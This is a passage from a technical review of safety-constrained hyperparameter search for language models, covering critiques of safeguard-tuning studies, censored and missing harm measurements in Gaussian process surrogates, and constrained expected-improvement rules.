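Using fewer prompts made the comparisons very noisy. Across the grid, the malware rate ranged from 38% to 60%, a spread of 22 points. With 10 prompts, the standard error of a single rate is more than 15 points, so the ranking on this measure was mostly luck. Even 50 prompts leave a lot of noise. Abdulkadir points out that the strict filter cut the malware rate from 48% to 38% when there were no safety instructions. But when only the last block of safety instructions was on, the same filter appears to raise the rate from 48% to 54%.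 A filter that only replaces answers with refusals is unlikely to increase harm, so at least the second change is probably noise.

The filter modes also have misleading names. The "mild" filter replaces an answer if the classifier's score is 0.5 or higher, while the "strict" one requires a score of at least 0.8, so "strict" replaces fewer answers. The results are consistent with these thresholds: averaged over the combinations of safety instructions, the malware rate was about 50% without a filter, 47% with "strict" and 44% with "mild". A reader who saw only the names would think that tighter filtering had made the system less safe.

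A more serious problem is that the same classifier both filtered the answers and scored them. On jailbreak prompts, it flagged 98% of exchanges without a filter and about 90% with the mild one, even though the mild filter had already replaced every answer that scored 0.5 or higher. The study does not state the score at which it counted an exchange as harmful. If that was also 0.5, every exchange still flagged must end in a canned refusal, and the classifier was probably reacting to the user's prompt rather than the answer. This is an inference, since the study does not report scores for individual exchanges, but it fits the observation in *SARSteer* that a judge flagged safe answers because of their topic.

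If the inference is right, the test prompts determined most of the jailbreak rate, and no configuration could have reduced that part. The optimiser could then affect only the remaining few percentage points, and much of that was noise. Abdulkadir suggests that the safeguards were too weak for these attacks. That may also be true, but the metric cannot show this.

A judge that assesses requests and answers separately would avoid this ambiguity. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, the *WildGuard* classifier labels whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful. When a harmful request gets a canned refusal, it should therefore label the request harmful and the answer harmless.

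The search also lacked a measure of performance. Its only score on harmless requests was the share of answers flagged as harmful, which Abdulkadir calls a proxy for over-refusal. Refusing a harmless request would tend to lower that share, so a configuration that over-refuses could score better. Abdulkadir presents the work as a small proof of concept and names the shared classifier and the wide confidence intervals as limitations. The work shows that connecting an optimiser to a set of safeguards is easy, but it gives little support to the claim that the chosen configuration is safer.

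### Less harm, or less usable answers?

d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, searched the settings that control how a model generates text. (The library of Seth and colleagues is also called SafeTune but is unrelated.) They varied five numerical settings, including the temperature, which controls randomness, and the repetition penalty, which discourages a model from reusing words. They also varied the system prompt. Their optimiser was the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II, which keeps a population of settings and recombines the better ones. It ran with 20 settings over 15 generations, minimising harm and maximising relevance.

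The model was Qwen3.5 0.8B, the most harmful of four small models in their first experiment. They ran a separate search for each of two harmful requests and repeated it ten times. For both requests, the tuned settings had significantly lower harm scores and higher relevance scores than the defaults. The best settings always had a repetition penalty below one, which encourages repetition. They conclude that repetition may make answers safer and more relevant.

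A less welcome explanation is that a setting that damages the model's writing might improve both scores. The judge counts an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant and useful. An answer that repeats itself may stop being useful, and then it counts as harmless even if its content is unsafe. Relevance is an automatic measure of how similar the answer is to the request, so an answer that keeps repeating the request's words could score well on it.

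The paper does not show which explanation is right. It prints part of one answer from the tuned model, which is coherent and steers the user towards something harmless, so the model did not produce only gibberish. But nobody checked the scores against human judgment, and the paper leaves a qualitative evaluation of the answers to future work. The analysis of which setting mattered most does not settle the question either, because it predicts the same automatic scores.

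Each harm score was also based on only five answers to a single request. A setting with a true harm rate of 40% gives five harmless answers in a row about 8% of the time. If all 300 settings in a run had that rate, about 23 of them would still score zero, and the algorithm would favour them. Scoring fresh answers to the same request would expose this selection bias.

To find out what the metric measures, people could read a random sample of answers generated with repetition penalties below and above one, without knowing which penalty produced each answer. They would sort the answers into helpful safe answers, refusals, harmful answers and unusable text. The team could also run the tuned settings on ordinary questions. If those answers become repetitive too, at least part of the drop in harm comes from a loss of ability.

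## Modelling harm from incomplete measurements

The chat team's records contain counts, corrected rates, lower bounds, pending results and gaps. The Gaussian process formulas given earlier require one number per trial, with the same noise level for every trial, so the team would have to convert each record to that form or discard it. The team can instead keep the Gaussian process and give each kind of record its own likelihood, which is the probability of that record at each possible harm rate.

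### A likelihood for each kind of record

A Gaussian process can take any value, whereas a harm rate lies between 0 and 1. One common solution is to model a transformed excess harm,

u(x) = Φ⁻¹(h(x)) − Φ⁻¹(L),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. It has the same sign as g(x), so a setting is still safe when u(x) ≤ 0. With a 5% limit, values of −1, 0 and 1 for u correspond to harm rates of 0.4%, 5% and 26%.

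Each record then contributes one factor, and the model multiplies the prior by all of them:

| Record | Example | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 9 flagged answers out of 188 | h⁹(1 − h)¹⁷⁹ |
| Estimate with a known error | 7%, standard error 1.8 points | Normal density at 7%, with mean h and standard deviation 1.8 points |
| Lower bound c | At least 4%, with noise τ | Φ((h − c)/τ) |
| Over the limit, value unknown | Reviewers stopped a plainly harmful test | Φ(u/α) |
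| No harm so far | One user, 45 of 90 days observed | 1 − h/2 |
| Not tested | No Portuguese prompts | 1 |

A factor of 1 leaves the prior unchanged, so an untested harm keeps its full uncertainty.

The factor for a count gets narrower as the test gets larger, so its precision doesn't have to be set separately. If the judge makes mistakes, the flagged rate from the judge-error equation replaces h.

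When estimates have unequal errors, the team replaces τ²I in the Gaussian process formulas with a diagonal matrix of the estimates' variances. Suppose it trains twice at one setting and gets 7% with a standard error of 1.8 points, then 4% with a standard error of 0.7. The plain average is 5.5%, but weighting each estimate by its precision gives 4.4%, which is below the limit. These weights reflect only the error of the harm test. If training runs at the same setting also differ from each other by 2 points (one standard deviation), both variances grow and the weighted average becomes 5.1%. Differences between runs affect counts too, so the surrogate needs a separate random term for each training run, and the team needs a few repeated runs to estimate that term's variance.

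When a measurement gives only a lower bound on harm, its factor in the likelihood is the probability that the harm is at least that high. Statisticians call this treatment of bounded values a Tobit likelihood, and *Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling* (2025) describes it as a standard choice for Gaussian processes. In the row for settings over the limit, α controls how certain the judgement is that a setting exceeds the limit. As α approaches zero, the factor becomes 1 above the limit and 0 below it.

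*Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (Wu, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) fits several such data types with one Gaussian process. It assumes that all the data come from the same underlying function and are independent given its values. Human labels and judge flags can meet that assumption if they come from different outputs and the model includes the term for training runs.

Wu and colleagues also use the method to add expert knowledge. In the chat example, the team can enter the original model's harm rate as an estimate, with a chosen tolerance, of the harm rate at a learning rate near zero. In three simulated problems, adding knowledge this way located the safe-side region more accurately than adding made-up yes-or-no observations. Very tight tolerances did not necessarily help, because they made the statistical model slow to adapt to new data.

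### Dropped records and invented values

Suppose reviewers report only that setting A is over the limit. Beforehand, u had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at A and at a neighbouring setting B, with a correlation of 0.8. Keeping only the positive half of the distribution moves the mean at A to √(2/π) = 0.80, which corresponds to a harm rate of about 20%. The probability that B is over the limit rises from 50% to

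1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π = 79.5%.

If the team drops the record, the probability stays at 50% and nothing steers the search away from B, or even A. Bussemaker, Saves and colleagues (2025) warn in *Surrogate-Based Optimization of System Architectures Subject to Hidden Constraints* that an optimiser that discards failed trials can keep proposing the same failing point.

Many teams enter a made-up number instead. The effect on B depends on which number they choose:

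| Entry for A | Mean of u at B | Standard deviation at B | Chance that B is over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Over the limit, value unknown | 0.64 | 0.77 | 80% |
| Exactly at the limit | 0 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Exactly 3 (91% harm) | 2.40 | 0.60 | 99.997% |

Entering the limit as the measured value is a poor choice, because the risk at B stays at 50% while the uncertainty shrinks as if someone had measured A. *Efficient Gaussian Process Modeling for Large Replicated and Censored Data* (Zhang, Kang and Li, 2026) shows the same effect on a simulated curve with 800 input points. When they replaced every value above a threshold with the threshold, the fitted curve was unrealistically flat there and its uncertainty was too small. When they removed those values, the model had no information about the region and its uncertainty was too wide. Using a likelihood that treats those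 values only as being above the threshold recovered the trend.

A high penalty, chosen out of caution, can make other settings seem too safe. For example, a squared exponential kernel might give three evenly spaced learning rates a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, and therefore 0.41 between the lowest and the highest. Suppose the middle one has a measured u of −0.5, a harm rate of 1.6%. From this measurement alone, the lowest has a 25% chance of being over the limit. Learning that the highest is over the limit reduces this chance to about 4%, because the smooth kernel extends the downward slope from the highest to the middle. If the team instead enters a value of 3 for the highest, the slope becomes much steeper and the chance falls to about one in a hundred million. Each extra unit of penalty at the highest learning rate lowers the prediction at the lowest by 0.64, although nobody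 has measured harm at either.

### The heterogeneous-likelihood model

Wang and Li (2023), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization under Partial Observations*, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2024, address searches in which a trial over the limit returns no values at all. One of their examples is a training job that runs out of memory and leaves only an error message. Their surrogate for each constraint is a Gaussian process with two likelihoods. A trial within the limit contributes a normal density around its measured value, and a trial over the limit contributes Φ(u/α), so the posterior is proportional to

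(Gaussian process prior) × ∏ N(yᵢ; uᵢ, σ²) × ∏ Φ(uⱼ/α),

where i runs over the trials within the limit and j over those above it. They set both σ and α to 10⁻⁶, which makes the measurements and the verdicts practically certain.

The factors for trials over the limit are not normal, so the usual formulas no longer apply. Wang and Li use expectation propagation, which replaces each of these factors with a normal stand-in and improves the stand-ins one at a time:

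1. Remove one record's stand-in. The distribution that remains at its setting, called the cavity, has mean μ₋ and variance σ₋².
2. Multiply the cavity by the true factor Φ(u/α) and calculate the mean and variance of the result. With s² = α² + σ₋², z = μ₋/s and r = φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ is the standard normal density, they are μ̂ = μ₋ + σ₋² r/s and σ̂² = σ₋² − σ₋⁴ r(z + r)/s².
3. Choose the new stand-in so that the cavity times the stand-in has this mean and variance. Its variance σ̃² satisfies 1/σ̃² = 1/σ̂² − 1/σ₋², and its mean is μ̃ = σ̃²(μ̂/σ̂² − μ₋/σ₋²).
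4. Go to the next record, and repeat until the stand-ins stop changing.

Each stand-in then acts as a virtual measurement with its own noise, and the ordinary Gaussian process formulas give the predictions. For setting A alone, the cavity distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, and the virtual measurement is 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.76. The resulting risk at B is 79.7%, close to the exact 79.5%.

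Unlike a fixed penalty, the virtual measurement also depends on other data. In the example with three learning rates, the harm rate of 1.6% measured at the middle one makes a very high harm rate at a neighbouring learning rate less plausible. The virtual measurement for the highest learning rate is then 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.34, which corresponds to a harm rate of about 15% instead of 35%.

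The paper's formula for the joint posterior covariance uses K where it should use the inverse of K. As a shortcut, Wang and Li also fit the length scales as if the virtual measurements were real, although these values already depend on the earlier length scales. With many violations and few measured values, the fit may therefore partly reinforce the earlier length scales.

The normal approximation is inaccurate at the tried settings. At A it has mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.60, which implies a 9% chance that A is safe, even though the record rules this out. Wang and Li acknowledge this limitation. The team should therefore rely on the record, not the surrogate, for settings already tested.

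Assuming near certainty is a bigger problem for harm. The model should use the harm estimate's actual standard error in place of σ, and reviewers can be wrong about whether a setting is over the limit. If they are wrong 10% of the time, both for settings over the limit and for settings under it, the factor becomes 0.1 + 0.8 Φ(u/α), and the risk at B is 74% instead of 80%.

### Other surrogates for missing values

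A plain feasibility classifier records only whether each trial was safe or unsafe and predicts the chance of each outcome at new settings. It discards how far each trial was from the limit. With a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring settings, if harm at one setting is measured exactly at 0.4%, its neighbour has a 9% chance of being over the limit. If the measurement is 4%, that chance is 44%. A classifier with the same prior gives 20% in both cases because both measurements are labelled safe.

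Wang and Li illustrate the difference with 36 evenly spaced settings, half of them without values. The classifier predicted three separate safe regions where there was only one, while their model found a single region that covered most of the true one. The illustration shows only one function, and in their experiments the richer model did not always improve other search methods.

Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) had earlier combined measured values and failures in a similar way in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*. Their four-legged robot learned to jump, but crashed if its motors drew too much current and shut down. Only successful jumps gave a current reading. The model treats a crash as a current above the shutdown threshold and a success as a noisy reading below it, and fits both by expectation propagation.

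Unlike Wang and Li, they also estimate the threshold, because nobody knew the current at which the robot would shut down. After 50 jumps the estimate was about 112 amperes. A harm search shouldn't estimate L this way, because L must not depend on the data. Estimating a threshold makes sense for an unknown limit that somebody else imposes, such as the share of harmful requests at which a judge's provider suspends the account.

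Marco and colleagues compared their method with three ways of penalising failed trials: assigning an upper bound on the cost, the cost of the starting point, or the worst cost so far. On a benchmark with ten parameters, 78% of their trials were safe, compared with 50–53% under the penalties. With six parameters, the gap was smaller (69% against 64–65%). Their method also found better solutions, but the penalised searches used a selection rule without a constraint, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the likelihood. A rival classifier-based method had a higher share of safe trials on all three benchmarks (81–96%), but it explored only near its starting point and found worse solutions on two of them.

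Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Bayesian Optimization With Censored Response Data*, tune software for speed and stop slow runs early, so they have only a lower bound on how long those runs would have taken. They fit a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to the complete runs as their surrogate. For each stopped run, they predict a normal distribution, cut off the part below the bound, and fill in values from the rest. Then they refit the forest and repeat.

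Filling in each stopped run with the mean of its remaining distribution made the model overconfident, so values are drawn from across that distribution instead. Each tree gets consistently low or consistently high draws, because independent draws for many stopped runs would average out and hide the uncertainty the runs share. Both the mean and the draws gave much lower errors than dropping the stopped runs or treating their bounds as exact values.

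The chat team can also save money by stopping a harm test early, and it can record the result as an ordinary count rather than a lower bound. If the judge flags 20 of the first 60 answers and the team stops there, the count contributes the factor h²⁰(1 − h)⁴⁰ to the likelihood. This holds as long as the prompts came in random order and the decision to stop depended only on the counts.

Most later work uses the same likelihood with other surrogates. *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations* (2020) trains groups of neural networks on lower bounds, and *Learned Offline Query Planning via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) adds timeouts to a Gaussian process approximation for large datasets. Zhang and colleagues handle repeated measurements and bounds together in datasets with thousands of records, far more than a search with tens of expensive trials produces.

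Their point that predictions near bounded values are not normal is more useful for a small search. They draw the hidden values, then the prediction, and take the interval from the draws. At setting A, the exact 95th percentile of u is 1.96, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives 1.79. The normal approximation understates the upper end, which matters most for harm.

### When a failed run says nothing about harm

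In the robot example, a crash was itself the violation. But when the chat team's training run diverges, the team has no model to test and can't tell from the failure alone whether harm would be over the limit. *Feasible-First Exploration for Constrained ML Deployment Optimization in Crash-Prone Hierarchical Search Spaces* (2026) therefore divides settings into those that crash, those that run but break a limit, and those that run within all limits.

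The diverged run should enter two models. It contributes a factor of 1 to the harm surrogate's likelihood and counts as a failure in a separate model of whether training succeeds. Without the second model, the search would have no record of the failure and could return to the same learning rate. Bussemaker and colleagues compared three ways to handle failed engineering simulations: rejecting them, replacing them with values derived from successful ones, and predicting where failures occur. Prediction with a Gaussian process worked best, provided that the search also required a minimum predicted chance of success. It solved a jet engine design problem in which half the simulations failed. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026), which tunes robots from people's preferences, instead records a crashed setting as losing virtual comparisons with safe ones. This steers the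 search away from crashes but doesn't estimate their probability.

Bussemaker and colleagues assume that a failing setting always fails. This assumption does not fit a timeout on a judge's server, after which the team should rerun the test. It also fits poorly when a run diverges with one random seed but not another, and the record should then keep both outcomes.

### Harm that has not had time to appear

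If harm can take 90 days to appear, a team that waits for full results before each new trial will finish very few trials. Doctors have the same problem when they look for a tolerable dose of a drug with late side effects. In 2000, Cheung and Chappell proposed weighting each patient by how much of their follow-up period has passed.

Let w be the fraction of the follow-up period that a patient has completed, and h the probability of harm by the end of it. A patient with no harm so far contributes a factor of 1 − wh to the likelihood, and a patient with harm contributes wh. If h is 0.3, a patient with no harm contributes 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 halfway through follow-up and 0.70 at the end. The lower factor is stronger evidence against h = 0.3, so a complete observation without harm carries more weight than a partial one.

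Suppose that 20 users have tried a setting for half the period and two have come to harm. Discarding the 18 pending users leaves two harmed users out of two, a rate of 100%. Counting all 18 as harm-free gives 10%. The weighted likelihood gives each pending user a weight of one half, so it is proportional to h²(1 − h/2)¹⁸, where h is the probability of harm over the full period. It is highest at h = 20%.

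The simple weight assumes that harm is equally likely to start at any time in the period. Agents that store more memory with use may become harmful mostly near the end. In that case, w should be the share of eventual harm that would have appeared by now, not the share of time that has passed. With 20 users and no harm at half time, the simple weight makes the data about 9 times as likely under a 10% harm rate as under a 30% rate. If only a tenth of the harm appears in the first half, the data are only 1.5 times as likely. The team can estimate the timing from earlier deployments or, if there are none, rerun the model with several plausible timings.

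The weighting also assumes that people don't stop using the system because of the harm. Hutter and colleagues make a similar exception in their medical example, where a patient who leaves a study gives a lower bound on survival only if they left for a reason other than death.

### Borrowing from related harms

Wu and colleagues' method suits several measurements of the same harm. Harm in English and harm in Portuguese are different quantities, so each needs its own function. A joint Gaussian process links these functions through the covariance Bⱼₘ k(x, x′), where k describes how similar two settings are and Bⱼₘ describes how strongly harms j and m vary together. *Deep Probabilistic Spatial Modeling for Multivariate Mixed-Type Responses* (2026) uses a related design for spatial data. All the outcomes share a representation, but each has its own likelihood, so one outcome can be a count and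 another a measured value.

Suppose English and Portuguese harm at a new setting each have a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and the limit is 0. If English harm is measured at u = −1.5, the prediction for Portuguese harm is −1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and its chance of being over the limit falls from 50% to 2%. This can save a test, but only if the true correlation is 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.8 from ten settings has a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95. If the true correlation is 0.34, the chance that Portuguese harm is over the limit is still 29%.

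If nobody has tested Portuguese at any setting, the data contain no information about the correlation, and the result depends on the team's assumption. Average harm can also differ between languages. After the Portuguese tuning by Hawkins and colleagues, harm rose far more in Portuguese than in English, so a model that assumed equal changes in both languages would have missed most of the rise.

A joint model also helps little when the records are already complete. If the team has measured both harms without noise at the same settings, a joint model of this form with fixed parameters gives exactly the same predictions as two separate models. A joint model helps by filling gaps and smoothing noisy measurements.

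### When harm hides its own measurement

Each of these models makes an assumption about why values are missing. To see the options side by side, suppose that the chance of a missing value at a setting is Φ(bu). At b = 0, harm has no effect on whether a value is missing. The larger b is, the more strongly the gaps concentrate above the limit. If all the team knows about setting A is that its value is missing, the chance that the neighbour B is over the limit is as follows:

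- at b = 0, 50%, as if the team had dropped the record;
- at b = 1, 69%;
- as b grows without limit, 80%, the result for a setting known to be over the limit.

This factor equals Φ(u/α) with b = 1/α. Wang and Li's model therefore suits searches in which only violations have missing values, and it overstates the risk when harmless failures also cause missing values. In the full model, trials with a measured value contribute 1 − Φ(bu) as well, since having a value is also evidence.

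The team cannot estimate b from its measurements alone, because the measurements needed to do so are missing. Any estimate relies on the assumed shapes of the curves. It is safer to fit the surrogate with several values of b and check which conclusions change, or to recover some of the missing measurements, for example with a judge that the team runs on its own machines.

The same problem arises within a trial. In trial 8 of the team's records, the judge flagged 9 answers, passed 179 and never saw the 12 that its provider blocked. Leaving aside the judge's own errors, let r be the chance that the provider blocks a harmful answer and q the chance that it blocks a harmless one. The three counts then have the probabilities

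- flagged: h(1 − r)
- passed: (1 − h)(1 − q)
- blocked: hr + (1 − h)q

The three probabilities must add up to 1, so the counts determine only two of them, which is not enough to solve for three unknowns. The harm rate h would be 4.8% if harmful and harmless answers were blocked at the same rate and 10.5% if only harmful answers were blocked, and both explanations fit the counts perfectly. More scored answers would not resolve the ambiguity, but having people label the 12 blocked answers would.

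### Checking the fit

Before relying on the surrogate's safe set, the team should check that its stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. Leave-one-out checking removes each trial in turn, predicts it from the others and compares the prediction with the measurement. If the measurements are normally distributed, the team can do this without refitting the model each time. With A = (K + D)⁻¹, where D holds the noise variances, the prediction error for trial i is [A(y − m)]ᵢ/Aᵢᵢ, and its expected variance, including measurement noise, is 1/Aᵢᵢ. About 95% of the errors should be within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. If one training run produced several measurements, the team should remove them together.

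With 30 trials, a correct model will have five or more errors outside this range less than 2% of the time, so five is a clear warning. Fewer than five is only weak reassurance, because the check would miss the problem about half the time if the intervals really covered only 85% of the measurements. The trials also tend to cluster where the search predicted good results, which makes each one easy to predict from its neighbours. Removing all trials with the same learning rate at once is a harder test and better indicates how accurate the model will be in untried regions.

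Prediction error can't be calculated for records without a value. Instead, the team can predict each trial's probability of exceeding the limit with that trial left out, add up these probabilities for all trials with a clear verdict, including the safe ones, and compare the total with the actual number of violations. If the probabilities add up to 4 and there were 9 violations, the surrogate is underestimating the risk. Expectation propagation gives approximate left-out predictions with no extra computation, because the cavity for a record is the prediction without that record's stand-in.

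*Conformal Bayes for Two-Sided Censored Gaussian Regression under Label Shift* (2026) calibrates a model of bounded values with conformal prediction, which sets the width of prediction intervals from errors on held-out data. Basic conformal prediction needs at least 19 held-out trials for a 95% interval, and many searches are too small to set aside that many.

Good average coverage can hide errors near the limit. Suppose the surrogate's left-out predictions for eight trials are between 3% and 7%, and the measured harm rates average 1.2 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.5. The surrogate then probably underestimates harm in the range where small errors change the verdict. The team should select these trials by predicted rather than measured harm, because a group chosen for high measurements will include some that are high by chance.

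Finally, the team should refit the model with another kernel. In the example with three learning rates, the middle one measured 1.6% and the highest was known only to be over the limit. The squared exponential kernel gave the lowest a 4% chance of exceeding it. With the same correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, the Matérn 5/2 kernel, which Marco and colleagues use, as do Wang and Li, gives about 8%, and the much rougher exponential kernel gives 25%. If the team accepts a 5% risk, the lowest learning rate is in the safe set only under the squared exponential kernel. With no evidence to favour that kernel, the team should class this learning rate as undetermined until it has measured harm there.

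## Choosing trials when an unsafe trial costs only computation

In the chat team's offline trials, the only loss from exceeding the harm limit is computation, so the team can let the search cross it. *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2026) points out that in constrained Bayesian optimisation, trials over the limit also provide useful data for the surrogate.

A team can check some limits without running a trial. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) recommends removing settings that break a known hard limit before the search starts. In one experiment by Gelbart and colleagues, a neural network had to have fewer than a million weights, which can be counted from the settings without training the network. The team can't rule out harmful settings this way, because it learns about harm only by training and testing.

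### Expected improvement, discounted for risk

The usual rule for such limits extends expected improvement. A new setting improves on the best performance so far, t, only if it is also safe, so the improvement is max(0, f(x) − t) when g(x) ≤ 0 and zero otherwise. If the surrogate's errors about performance and harm are independent, the average of this quantity is the product of two averages:

EIC(x) = EI(x) × Pr(g(x) ≤ 0) = EI(x) × Φ(−μ_g(x)/σ_g(x)),

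where μ_g and σ_g are the predicted mean and standard deviation of the excess harm. Schonlau and colleagues proposed this constrained expected improvement in 1998, and several groups, including Gelbart's, took it up again around 2014. With the transformed excess harm u from the previous section, the formula is the same with u in place of g.

Two candidates show how it works:

| Candidate | Expected improvement | Chance of being safe | Score |
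|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.040 | 50% | 0.0200 |
| B | 0.025 | 90% | 0.0225 |

A has the larger expected improvement, but B has the higher score, so the team tries B. If there are several harm limits, the formula multiplies by the probability of meeting each one. A setting with a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent limits has only about a 60% chance of meeting them all.

Treating the errors in predicted quality and predicted harm as independent is a strong assumption. A higher learning rate may raise both quality and harm, and then a setting that turns out better than predicted will often turn out more harmful too. Candidate A, for example, has a predicted quality equal to t, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a predicted harm rate at the limit. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the correct score is 0.010, half of what the product gives. Assuming independence therefore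 leads the search to run too many trials on settings whose quality and harm rise together.

### The required confidence, and what to do before anything is safe

In the formula, t is the performance of the best safe setting so far. Gelbart and colleagues apply their required confidence here too, so t is the best predicted performance among the settings that meet the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 5%, a setting with a predicted quality of 6.2 and an 84% chance of being safe does not count. If the next best setting has a predicted quality of 5.3 and is almost certainly safe, t is 5.3.

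Early in a search, there may be no setting that reaches the required confidence, so t does not exist. Gelbart and colleagues then ignore performance and try the setting with the highest probability of being safe. They argue that each setting is either safe or not, so repeated trials will either confirm that it is safe or lower that probability until the search moves to another setting. This can take very long when the true harm rate is near the limit. If the rate is 5.2% and the limit is 5%, it takes about 50,000 prompts for the difference to equal two standard errors.

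Hernández-Lobato, Gelbart and colleagues (2015), in *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search*, object that the rule wastes what the team already knows about performance. An alternative from Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, sets a low baseline b, the value of ending the search with nothing safe, and scores each candidate by

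(μ_f(x) − b) × Pr(g(x) ≤ 0),

where μ_f is the predicted performance. With a baseline of 1, a candidate with a predicted quality of 6 and a 30% chance of being safe scores 1.5. Another with a quality of 4.5 and a 35% chance scores 1.2, although Gelbart's rule would choose it. Below a baseline of −4.5 the two rules agree.

The chat team can mostly avoid this phase by including a learning rate close to zero among the first trials. This should give the search a safe but poor setting to improve on.

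### When the best setting so far is uncertain

In the example with t = 5.3, the rule keeps rerunning the setting with quality 6.2 until its probability of being safe passes 95% or drops. That setting's apparent improvement is 0.9, which multiplied by its 84% chance of being safe gives a score of 0.76. A new candidate with a predicted quality of 6.0, a standard deviation of 0.4 and an 80% chance of being safe scores only 0.57. Letham and colleagues criticise the rule for repeating good settings in this way when the noise is high.

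Their own rule, noisy expected improvement, averages over the uncertainty instead of choosing one value of t. They developed it at Facebook for randomised experiments on live systems, and report running dozens of optimisations with it. It works as follows:

1. Draw one plausible set of true performance and harm values for all the tried settings from the surrogates.
2. Treat these values as exact, and find the best safe setting among them.
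3. Calculate constrained expected improvement for each candidate relative to that setting.
4. Repeat with many draws and average the results.

In 84% of the draws, the setting with a quality of 6.2 is safe and t is 6.2. In the other 16%, t is 5.3. If the draws leave the new candidate's own prediction unchanged, its average improvement is 0.84 × 0.079 + 0.16 × 0.71 = 0.18, and its score falls from 0.57 to 0.14. The lower score is fairer because the team probably already has a safe setting with a quality of 6.2.

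The same calculation also draws plausible results for trials that are still running, so a team with four machines can start four different runs instead of four near-copies. In simulations, Letham and colleagues found that the method did better than existing ones on noisy problems with constraints.

Noisy expected improvement never counts rerunning a tried setting as an improvement, because each draw treats the tried settings as known. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) notes that critics have called the method overly explorative for this reason. This is a drawback when measuring harm, because the team may need another 500 prompts for the 6.2 setting. If it kept the trained model, running them would take far less computation than a training run. The method works well for choosing new settings, but the team needs another rule for deciding when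 to retest old ones.

### When violations return no values

Constrained expected improvement works fairly well when every trial returns both a performance score and a harm rate. Wang and Li study searches in which an unsafe trial returns neither, and explain why the rule then keeps sampling regions already known to be safe. The rule multiplies expected improvement by the predicted probability of safety. An unsafe trial lowers that probability nearby but adds no data to the performance surrogate, so expected improvement there is unchanged and the product falls. The search then returns to the known safe region, where the probability is close to one, and other safe regions remain undiscovered.

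Their balanced version replaces the probability of being safe with a larger weight for settings that may lie on the boundary. Let r = μ_g/σ_g be the standardised excess harm. The weight is

min{1, Φ(−r) × [1 + Φ(β − r) − Φ(−β − r)]},

and the score is expected improvement times this weight. The difference Φ(β − r) − Φ(−β − r) is the probability that the true excess harm lies within β standard deviations of zero, so β sets how wide a band around the limit counts as possible boundary. For β = 1, the weights are:

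| Standardised excess harm r | Chance of being safe | Balanced weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Settings that are probably safe all get the full weight, so expected improvement alone decides between them. Settings whose safety is doubtful gain the most weight, while those that are almost certainly unsafe stay close to zero because the weight can never exceed twice the probability. With these weights, candidate A scores 0.034 and B scores 0.025, so the team now tries A. The weight is no longer a probability, so reporting 0.50 as the chance that the third setting is safe would overstate that chance by more than half.

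### How the balanced version performed

Wang and Li tested the method on eight problems. Four were mathematical or engineering benchmarks, and four were closer to practice. Of the latter, two involved tuning a machine-learning model with a limit on its size, and two involved tuning the controller of a simulated lander or swimmer with a limit on fuel or energy. Wang and Li set β to 1.96. Each search began with 11 trials per hyperparameter, followed by 100 chosen by the rule, and they repeated every search 20 times.

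The rivals were constrained expected improvement, Thompson sampling and an entropy search. Thompson sampling draws one possible version of each function from the surrogates and tries the best safe setting in that draw. An entropy search picks the trial that should give the most information about the optimum. The median results on the practical problems were:

| Problem | Constrained expected improvement | Entropy search | Thompson sampling | Balanced version | Share of balanced trials within the limit |
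|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (error, lower is better) | 0.281 | 0.271 | 0.283 | 0.274 | 26% |
| Digit recognition (accuracy) | 0.981 | 0.983 | not reported | 0.982 | 66% |
| Lander (reward) | 255 | 255 | 247 | 260 | 70% |
| Swimmer (reward) | 322 | 244 | not reported | 350 | 77% |

For digits and the swimmer, where a violation left both performance and the constraint value unobserved, the table gives the better of two surrogates for each competing method. The balanced version had the best median on both control problems and all four benchmarks. The entropy search did slightly better on the two hyperparameter problems, which are closest to the chat team's. The balanced version beat constrained expected improvement on all eight problems, but had more violations on some. On the lander, for example, 70% of its trials met the limit, compared with 82% for constrained expected improvement.

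The budget makes these results hard to apply to a small search. For two hyperparameters, it would be 22 + 100 = 122 trials, more than the 120 in a full grid of 20 learning rates and six batch sizes. On four of the eight problems, including both hyperparameter problems, constrained expected improvement could be more efficient over the first 10 to 20 trials after the initial ones. A team that can run only 30 trials may finish before the balanced version becomes more efficient. The constraints in these experiments were also much easier to measure than harm, since measuring a model's size involves no sampling noise and no judge.

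Wang and Li prove that the best safe result found by the balanced version converges to the true optimum as the number of trials goes to infinity. The theorem assumes that at least one tried setting is safe and that all constraint values are observed, and it gives no rate of convergence. It does not cover the case they designed the method for, in which constraint values are missing after a violation. The support for the method in that case comes from the experiments.

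### Searches that return only yes or no

Sometimes a trial shows only whether a model is acceptable, not how harmful it is, as when reviewers simply pass or fail it. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Max-Value Entropy Search* (Perrone, Shcherbatyi and colleagues at Amazon, 2019) adapts entropy search to this case. The method chooses trials to reduce uncertainty about how well the best safe setting performs, rather than about which setting it is, and this makes the calculation much simpler.

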